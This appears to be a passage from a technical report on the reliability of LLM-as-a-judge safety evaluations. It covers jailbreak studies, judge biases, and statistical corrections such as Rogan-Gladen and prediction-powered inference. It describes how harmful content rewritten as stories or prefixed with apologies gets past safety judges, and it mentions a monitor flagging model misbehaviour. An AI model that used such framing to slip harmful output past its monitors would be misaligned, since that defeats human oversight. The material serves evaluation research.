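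A judge that agrees well with people on average can also be weak on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for a Gemini judge, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three was no better than Gemini alone, at 0.74. By criterion, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.97 for whether a reply failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 for whether it embellished the user's delusion. A judge only has to look for a referral to see if one is missing, but it has to understand the delusion to tell whether a reply added to it.

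### Responses that come from attacks

Judges did much worse in a study of jailbreaks. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* and found that four judges performed only slightly better than chance on average.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a published test set, and put them to four downloadable target systems, ranging from the small Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B. They used five methods:

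- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, several times.
- GCG adds a string of characters that makes the target more likely to begin by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE searches for such a string with the help of a judge's scores.
- PAIR has a second language model keep rewriting the request.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly scrambled versions and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

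A separate judge, StrongREJECT, then screened all the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. The labelling scale ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

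The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also says that there were fewer responses at each step up the scale, which is consistent with most of them being harmless. If the counts are right, people agreed with StrongREJECT on only about one in five of the responses it had flagged. That figure would not apply to ordinary tests, because a method that tries thousands of versions and keeps what a judge flags will collect the judge's false alarms.

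Schwinn and colleagues tested the four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the labelled responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of target and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge scored 45% on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on direct requests to Gemma-27B. The paper gives the average accuracy over all the judges as 53% in one part and 57% in another.

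Moving the threshold didn't help. For JailJudge on Llama's responses, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across the attacks. Random scores would give 50%. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. Accuracy did rise to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests whose responses were easiest to judge.

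These errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

The study's main limitation is that people saw only the responses StrongREJECT had flagged, so the study can't measure a judge's accuracy on all responses or how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals and 100 responses that StrongREJECT flags. A judge that gets every refusal and 55 of the flagged responses right is 95.5% accurate overall, but its accuracy would be 55% in a study of the flagged responses alone.

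Schwinn and colleagues left out the unflagged responses because nearly all were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. This is reasonable for studying hard cases, but "a coin flip" describes how these judges performed on responses that another judge had already flagged, many of which are inherently confusing.

Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers judged whether the target was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice, and they counted partial help with heavy caveats as harmful. Llama Guard could apply its own list of harms correctly and still disagree with the labellers.

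Two of the same judges did far better a year earlier in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 responses from another jailbreak collection, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. HarmBench's judge agreed with the majority on 83% of the responses and Llama Guard 3 on 92%. Both studies used balanced samples, so the difference must come mostly from which responses they included. Eiras and colleagues also warn that some judges may have been trained on this collection or very similar data, which would inflate their scores.

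### Stories and apologies

Eiras and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether style affects a judge. They had a language model rewrite the 100 responses as bullet points, as news and as stories, without changing the content. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of them. Bullet points made little difference to the judges, but stories made three of the four miss more harm. The table gives the paper's rates as counts out of 50.

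| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | As stories | Safe responses flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

WildGuard's increase rests on five responses, and a different sample of 50 might give a different number. The effect on HarmBench's judge is harder to dismiss, because that judge missed three times as many harmful responses when they were written as stories. If an office assistant writes its insults as stories, its score may improve even though it is just as insulting. People can also deliberately manipulate a judge by adding text to a response that makes the judge more likely to pass it.

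Apologies have a similar effect. AI systems often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety even when harmful content follows it. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this on 11 judges of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Each judge compared two responses to the same request and either chose the safer one or called a tie.

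In one test, AI judges compared two copies of the same response, one of which began with an added apology for being unable to answer. The correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with the apology by 97 percentage points (wins minus losses), GPT-4o by 83 and GPT-4o mini by 76. Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

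The bias looks larger in this test than it would in use, because the two texts differ only in the apology. In a more realistic test, the responses came from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points, while changing the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29. Judges such as Foundry's score one response at a time, so order can't affect them, but an apology could. A test with pairs doesn't show by how much.

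The 11 judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, and on less than 60% of pairs about self-harm. Agreement was low partly because people could choose the better-written response when two were equally safe, while the judges were instructed to call a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed with people could still be swayed by apologies, as could their best panel of three judges. Repeating the test at temperature 0 changed up to 5.7% of a judge's choices, but no model's overall win rate moved by more than one point.

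Wording still affects newer judges' verdicts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested this by rewriting replies on matters such as credit scores and hiring in ten ways that changed their tone, length or order but not their facts. Safety verdicts matched across versions 78% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 98% for the other four judges. Some of the changed verdicts may be justified, since one version made the recommendation more forceful, and forceful financial advice can be less safe than cautious advice.

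### The judge's own idea of harm

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tests whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, follow the definition of harm in their instructions or apply their own. In most of the tests, the judges decided whether a user's request was safe, but the paper reports similar results for responses.

With a standard definition of harm, the judges' average balanced accuracy was between 66% and 78%, depending on the dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers deliberately made two of the three datasets hard, with safe requests that resemble unsafe ones and slang that the judges might not know.

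The researchers then removed the definition from the judge's instructions, and accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the judges had already learned a similar definition in training. They wrote two variants to test whether a judge would follow a different definition. One treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual dataset, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%.

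Most of the judges could apply an unfamiliar rule to harmless texts. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they sorted texts about sports and other harmless subjects almost perfectly. But when Alloula and colleagues tested the same rule on harmful requests that didn't mention sport, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still marked 15% to 45% of them as unsafe. This tendency may be good in an assistant, but it is a drawback in a judge that is supposed to apply the rule it is given.

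Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" more than doubled the judges' response to the changed definitions on the multilingual requests. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons. In one of the others it fell from 68% to 49%, so a company that tries this would need to check the result against its own labels.

A judge that has learned to reserve a 4 or 5 for attacks on social groups may give a 2 to a direct insult aimed at Tom, regardless of the company's rubric. The grades would then follow definitions other than the ones the company put in its instructions. The choice of model also matters, because GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted best to new definitions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among those that adapted least.

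Judges also differ from one another. In English, the six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* agreed fairly well on whether responses about violence and other overt harms were safe, with 92% raw agreement and a chance-corrected score of 0.60. For advice and automated decisions in fields such as finance, raw agreement was 74% and the corrected score was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One reason was that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. That policy is defensible, but the other judges didn't apply it, and the study had no human labels to show which judges were right.

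Judges that flag similar shares of responses can still disagree about which ones are unsafe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, Llama Guard flagged 14% of responses on average, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. But kappa between pairs of these judges was only 0.47 to 0.66, so they often flagged different responses.

### Judges from the same family, and older judges

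A judge may also favour responses from its own model family. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant cite earlier work that found this bias in general writing tasks. They list it as a possible flaw in their own study, where GPT-4o sometimes compared a response from GPT-3.5 Turbo with one from another company's model, but they didn't measure the bias.

In safety tests, the bias could come from shared training as well as a familiar style. If a company trains its judge and its target system to treat the same things as unsafe, the judge will tend to approve the target's mistakes. This is plausible because Alloula and colleagues found that their judges relied heavily on what they had learned about safety in training, but the study didn't compare verdicts on related and unrelated models.

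The study of the six judges offers weak evidence that a judge may favor its own replies. GPT-4o mini wrote all the replies and was also one of the judges. It gave the same safety verdict, apparently "safe", to every original and translated reply about advice and decisions. But judges from other companies also rated most of these replies safe, so GPT-4o mini may simply have been lenient.

Researchers can reduce the risk without settling the question. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used a judge from a company whose models it didn't test. *EUDAIMONIA* rescored all its responses with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which comes from the main judge's company. Foundry offers neither option, so if a customer's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, an OpenAI model will also grade it.

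The judge's age is a separate problem. Foundry's judge in April 2026 was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and customers may use it to grade much stronger systems. None of these studies tests that combination directly. The closest evidence comes from Alloula and colleagues, who collected 194 requests that depend on slang or events from after July 2024, close to when many of their judges' training data ended. For example, an older judge might read "learn Chinese" as career advice, when in sports slang it means that a player is playing badly enough to be sent to a club in China.

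A short explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines precision with the share of unsafe items caught. With the explanation, some weaker judges came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Users of Foundry's hate evaluator can't add such an explanation, as they could if they wrote the judge's instructions themselves.

An older judge probably has less trouble with new slang than with technical content from stronger systems. It can recognise an insult from a stronger system as well as from a weak one, but it may not be able to tell whether a complicated piece of code contains a backdoor or whether instructions for making a poison would work. The human labels in Schwinn and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they record whether the target tried to comply, not whether its instructions were correct.

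A newer or more capable model isn't always a better judge. Alloula and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to judge more accurately, but with many exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was among the worst judges on their multilingual requests but had the highest F1 score of the 13 judges on the requests with new slang. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. It also left more than 10% of one dataset ungraded because a safety filter blocked the material.

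## How a judge's errors change a safety score

A judge's misses and false alarms rarely cancel out completely. The remaining error in the score depends on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and how common harmful responses are.

### From error rates to a score

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that sorts responses into safe and unsafe. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags wrongly. If $\alpha$ is the true share of unsafe responses, the judge's score will on average be

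$$\text{expected score} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ is the share of all responses that are unsafe and flagged, and $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$ is the share that are safe and flagged. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for attack success rates, but it applies equally to defect rates. A judge that grades severity has a separate TPR and FPR at each threshold.

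In the example of the sarcastic office assistant, the judge flagged 12 of the 32 demeaning replies and no harmless ones. Its TPR was 37.5% and its FPR was 0, so the score was 6%, although 16% of the replies were demeaning.

That judge understated the harm, but many judges overstate it. False alarms and missed harms cancel only when the true rate is $\alpha = \text{FPR}/(\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR})$, which is one third for a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Below this rate the score is too high on average, and above it the score is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) derives the same crossover for judges that mark answers right or wrong. A product that is nearly ready for release should have few harmful responses, so false alarms are likely to inflate its score unless the FPR is very small.

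*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests, includes a judge of this kind. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people called unsafe (a TPR of 98%) and 43 of the 314 that people called safe (an FPR of 14%). If those rates held generally, a target system that never produced anything harmful would still score about 14%.

The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds and that its method probably works better than the scores indicate. The upper bound is reasonable for any true rate below about 90%. The conclusion about the method is less secure. If the judge's error rates stay the same, every measured difference is the real difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so a 10-point improvement appears as 8.5 points. But this judge raised false alarms because it reacted to the topic of a response. If the method also made refusals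 mention the topic less often, false alarms would fall along with real harm, and the scores could exaggerate the improvement.

### Equal systems, unequal scores

A judge may make more errors on one system than on another, so using the same judge for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate and the judge is equally accurate on both. The TPR and FPR below follow from their figures.

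| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

For system A, the score is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The whole difference comes from the judge, which makes B look less safe by flagging both its harmful and harmless responses more often than A's. Testing more responses would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Reporting the judge's accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both.

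Something similar has happened with real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite HarmBench's finding that attack success rates fall as responses get longer. Adding text to the end of a harmful response seldom makes it harmless, so a more plausible explanation is that the judge's error rates vary with length.

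A judge's error rate can also differ between attacks. Some jailbreaks add strings of gibberish to a request, which may make the target system produce nonsense that a judge flags as harmful. While developing one attack, researchers found that their judge flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker, and they had to filter those responses out.

Errors like these can reverse a ranking. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion scored the same jailbreak on two Claude models with two judges, one that followed fixed rules and one based on ChatGPT. Chouldechova and colleagues quote the results:

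| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku was the safer model according to the rules but much the less safe according to ChatGPT. Both models are now old, so the figures are useful only as an example of how much the choice of judge can change a result. The scores alone can't show which judge was right, but the formula narrows down why they disagreed. A judge with the same TPR and FPR on both models, and a TPR higher than its FPR, will on average put them in the right order. Unless the reversal was due to chance, at least one judge must therefore have had different error rates on the two models, or the judges must have used different definitions of harm.

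### Rare harms

False alarms matter most when real harm is rare. Suppose 1% of the office assistant's replies are truly demeaning, and the company's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. These are the results for 10,000 replies:

| | Demeaning | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |

The score is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged replies are harmless. Yet the judge classifies about 95% of all replies correctly, which most people would consider good.

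If the judge became slightly stricter and its FPR rose from 5% to 6%, it would flag 594 harmless replies instead of 495, and the score would rise to 6.84% with no change in the assistant. The score would rise less, to 6.70%, if the FPR stayed at 5% and the assistant became twice as likely to demean people.

The score could also rise even if the company eliminated every demeaning reply. If the FPR rose to 6% at the same time, the score would go up from 5.85% to 6%.

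### Working backwards from a score

Anyone who knows the TPR and FPR can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the rare-harm example, it gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%, which is correct. It also gives 50% for each system in the earlier comparison, provided the calculation uses the judge's TPR and FPR on that system.

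The estimator fails if the TPR equals the FPR, because the denominator is then zero. A judge with equal rates flags safe and unsafe responses equally often, so its score contains no information about the true rate. If the two rates are close but not equal, the division magnifies small errors.

When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate (FPR) can make the corrected defect rate absurd, even with a good judge. If the company believed that the FPR was 6% when it was really 5%, its corrected defect rate would be slightly below zero. If it believed that the FPR was 4%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, more than twice the true rate.

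Companies don't know these rates exactly, because they have to estimate them by having people label some of the responses that the judge graded. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval (a 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time). Leaving aside some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + (1-\hat{\alpha})^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_{\text{safe}}} + \hat{\alpha}^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_{\text{unsafe}}}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

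where $s$ is the judge's score on $n$ responses, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ and $m_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of responses that people labelled safe and unsafe.

Suppose people label another 400 of the office assistant's replies, chosen at random, and find 396 harmless and four demeaning. If the company treats its estimates of the TPR and FPR as exact, the 95% interval around its corrected 1% runs from about 0.5% to 1.5%. If it includes the uncertainty in those estimates, the interval runs from zero to about 3.6%. Nearly all the extra width comes from the FPR, which has a margin of error of about two percentage points when measured on 396 replies, so grading a million more replies with the judge would hardly narrow the interval.

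Lee and colleagues tested their interval on simulated data, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels in each run. Their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals based on raw scores almost always missed it, except at a few values of that rate.

The correction needs human labels, which the company could instead use to estimate the defect rate directly. Lee and colleagues derive when the direct estimate is better. For a judge that is right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses, their formula implies that the corrected score is better than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels only if the true defect rate is between about 6% and 94%. For a judge that is right 99% of the time, the range is about 1% to 99%. These ranges assume unlimited judge grades, so even a very good judge can be less informative than a few hundred human labels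 when harms are rare.

They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on which of two responses is better. None was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat one based on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, their example of an easier task.

### Correcting for false alarms alone

A simpler correction is to have people check only the flagged responses and multiply the score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe. Schwinn and colleagues did this in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

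In the rare-harm example, precision is 90/585, or 15.4%. Multiplying the raw score of 5.85% by this precision gives 0.9%, which is much closer to the true 1% but leaves out the ten demeaning replies that the judge passed. In general, the result is TPR × $\alpha$, so it is correct only if the judge catches every harmful reply. With a TPR of 50%, it would be half the true rate.

The complete calculation adds the missed harm:

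$$\alpha = \text{precision} \times \text{score} + \text{miss share} \times (1 - \text{score})$$

The miss share is the share of passed responses that are unsafe. Estimating it requires people to read and label some of the responses that the judge passed. Schwinn and colleagues had no such labels, so their corrected rates leave out any successful attacks that the judge missed.

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above. A person could read them in an afternoon and learn the monitor's precision, but would have to search the other 54,184 tasks to find any serious misbehaviour it missed.

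Precision also depends on how common harm is, so a figure from one test set may be wrong for another. The same judge has a precision of 15% when 1% of replies are demeaning and 67% when 10% are.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating the TPR or FPR. People label a random sample of the responses, and the judge grades the same sample. The tester subtracts the human score on the sample from the judge's score on it, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the remaining responses.

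Suppose the judge flags 5.85% of 10,000 replies as demeaning. On a further random sample of 400, it flags 24 (6%), while people flag five (1.25%). The judge's rate on the sample is 4.75 percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 5.85% − 4.75%, or 1.1%. This correction is right on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and makes a smaller adjustment:

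$$\hat{\alpha} = \text{human rate on sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the rest} - \text{judge's rate on sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge is more informative. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 removes the judge's influence. In the example, the best weight is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 1.23%. The judge hardly changes the estimate because most of its flags are false alarms.

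Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI gives narrower intervals than the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and PPI++ with the best weight gives narrower ones still. The table applies their formulas to the office assistant, with 10,000 judged replies, 400 human labels and the same judge (TPR 90%, FPR 5%).

| Method | 95% margin if the true rate is 1% | 95% margin if the true rate is 30% |
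|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.0 points | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.6 | ±3.0 |
| PPI | ±2.2 | ±2.7 |
| PPI++ | ±0.9 | ±2.5 |

The margins at 1% are rough because 400 replies would contain only about four demeaning ones. Still, the margins show that the judge makes a big difference when harm is common and very little when it is rare. At 1%, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge.

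Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on about 1,400 human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and the methods used 10% of the human labels. PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should, with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they covered most of the possible values and were likely to include the true one anyway. In some comparisons, intervals around the raw scores never contained the true rate.

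But the judges may have added little even to PPI++. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ was more reliable than the raw scores, but this test doesn't show that it saved any human labeling.

Uncorrected scores can also make two equally good systems look different. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which several kinds of judge bias caused ordinary significance tests on raw judge scores to find false differences far more often than the intended 5%. Tests corrected with prediction-powered inference (PPI) stayed close to 5%. The samples had between 60 and 400 items, a realistic size for many safety tests, and the pattern was similar with real judge data. The simulations selected the human-labelled items at random, as PPI requires.

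### Reusing a correction

Human labels are expensive, so companies will be tempted to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the results for every later test. Whether this works depends on the method.

PPI can give a wrong estimate if the true rate changes after the judge's gap is measured. Suppose the company measured the gap on an early version of its assistant, when 10% of replies were demeaning. The judge would have scored that version at 13.5%, a gap of 3.5 points. If the new version has a true rate of 1% and a score of 5.85%, subtracting the old gap gives 2.35%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 1%, because it depends only on the TPR and FPR staying the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wider intervals. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the labelled and test sets.

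The TPR and FPR may change, though, particularly if the new version writes differently. In the comparison of systems A and B, using A's error rates to correct B's score gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, which would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to exam-style biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw scores put it about 12 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator with shared error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. In both cases the intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

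Separate error rates for each model made the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly identified Gemma as the better model, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals missed the true value. The judges were poor at marking Gemma's answers, with TPRs only 9 and 18 points above their FPRs. In mathematics, where the judges were better and the models almost equally accurate, PPI++ correctly found no clear difference, while the raw scores and the shared correction both indicated that Qwen was better.

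The same arithmetic applies to safety grades, although the judge in this example graded exam answers. Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a score is corrected, which models the human labels came from, what the confidence interval includes, and how accurate the judge was on each model. He summarises accuracy as TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, and treats a difference in J between models as a warning against sharing a correction between them. Comparing J would miss the problem with systems A and B, because J is 0.6 for both. Fiedler says that similar values of J are necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction, and he also asks for the underlying error rates, which would reveal the problem.

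Foundry's customers can still correct a defect rate, but they have to label their own responses to do it.

### Checking a score against a limit

Sometimes a company needs only a yes or no, such as whether its defect rate is below 2%. Comparing the raw score with 2% would be wrong, because a judge with an FPR of 5% would fail a perfectly safe system. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit to the judge's scale instead:

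$$\text{adjusted limit} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true limit}$$

With the office assistant's judge, a 2% limit on the true rate becomes a 6.7% limit on the score. The method then lowers the score limit to allow for uncertainty in the score, the TPR and the FPR, so that an unsafe system has only a small chance of passing. With 400 human labels and a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system whose true rate is 2%, the score would have to be below about 4.8% to pass. An assistant that never demeaned anyone would score about 5%, so it would fail more often than it passed.

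The test is this strict because the judge's error rates are not known. Feng and colleagues found that every practical method they tried, including versions of PPI, was weaker than a test that used the exact rates. The PPI versions were better at recognising safe systems than Feng and colleagues' own method. They argue that their method is still useful because its explicit TPR and FPR help testers decide which judge to use and whether a judge is good enough to improve on human labels.

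### One try or many

A many-try rate counts a request as a success if any of several tries works, so it is usually higher than a single-try rate, even with a perfect judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues chose the number 392 because of a published comparison between two jailbreaks on Llama 2. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, and the study concluded that the first was more effective. But the first attack produced 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the second produced only one. The two percentages measured different things, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

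Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

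You can't always calculate an attack's many-try success rate from its single-try rate. Suppose an attack works every time on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80. Its success rate is 20% with either one try or 49. An attack that works 20% of the time on every request has the same single-try rate, but with 49 tries it succeeds on nearly all of them. In the Llama experiments, raising the temperature had a similar but milder effect. The single-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, while the many-try rate rose because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

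A many-try rate is more relevant if attackers can keep trying, and a single-try rate is closer to what happens when someone asks once. A fair comparison gives both systems or attacks the same number of tries.

More tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge has an FPR of 5% and its errors are independent, a target system that never complies will appear to have complied at least once in 50 tries for 92% of requests. With an FPR of 1%, the figure is still 39%. Real errors are probably less independent, because a judge that correctly passes one refusal will tend to pass similar ones. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a single flagged response from Best-of-N, the attack that tries thousands of scrambled versions of a request, was weak evidence that the attack had worked. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request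 instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is actually harmful.

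## Why the same request can receive different grades

A hosted judge can pass a response and then fail the same response later that day, even if nobody has changed the model or the rubric. Some of this variation is intended, because language models choose their words partly at random. The rest comes from the way servers do arithmetic, which a customer can't control.

### How a judge picks a grade

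A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/T)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities.

Suppose the office assistant writes, "The toaster has asked to be moved away from Tom." Under the company's own rubric, a 3 (mild teasing) passes and a 4 (a direct insult) fails. If the logit for "3" is 0.1 higher than the logit for "4", and every other grade is very unlikely, the judge returns a 3 in 52.5% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 73% at a temperature of 0.1. It returns a 4 in the rest. A reply that is easier to grade might have a gap of 5 between its top two logits, and the judge would then give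 it the same grade more than 99% of the time even at a temperature of 1.

The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at exactly 0. Software instead treats 0 as an instruction to always take the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Setting top_k to 1 does the same thing by removing every other candidate.

Changing the temperature never changes which token has the highest logit, so lowering it makes a judge's grades more consistent but does not improve its judgment. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a small test in which a judge scored 30 exchanges five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an exchange's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the correlation between the average scores and the known level of sycophancy was about 0.88 at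 all three temperatures. The exchanges came from only three widely spaced levels of sycophancy, which made them easy to rank.

With greedy decoding, the toaster reply should get a 3 every time. On a hosted judge it may not.

### Rounding, and other people's requests

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds a 4 to the 1,000 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they do a vast number of additions to produce each logit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of eight numbers that can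 add up to 102 different totals, depending on the order.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes many engineers' view that a language model's answers vary because the chip's cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same answer each time. Kernels, the small programs that do these calculations, normally add numbers in a fixed order when a model is writing text.

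The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing. Servers group requests from different users into batches because this is more efficient. In a large batch, each core can work out a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. This changes the rounding and shifts the logits slightly. Users can't see the other requests, so the effect looks random even though the server would produce the same output from the same batch.

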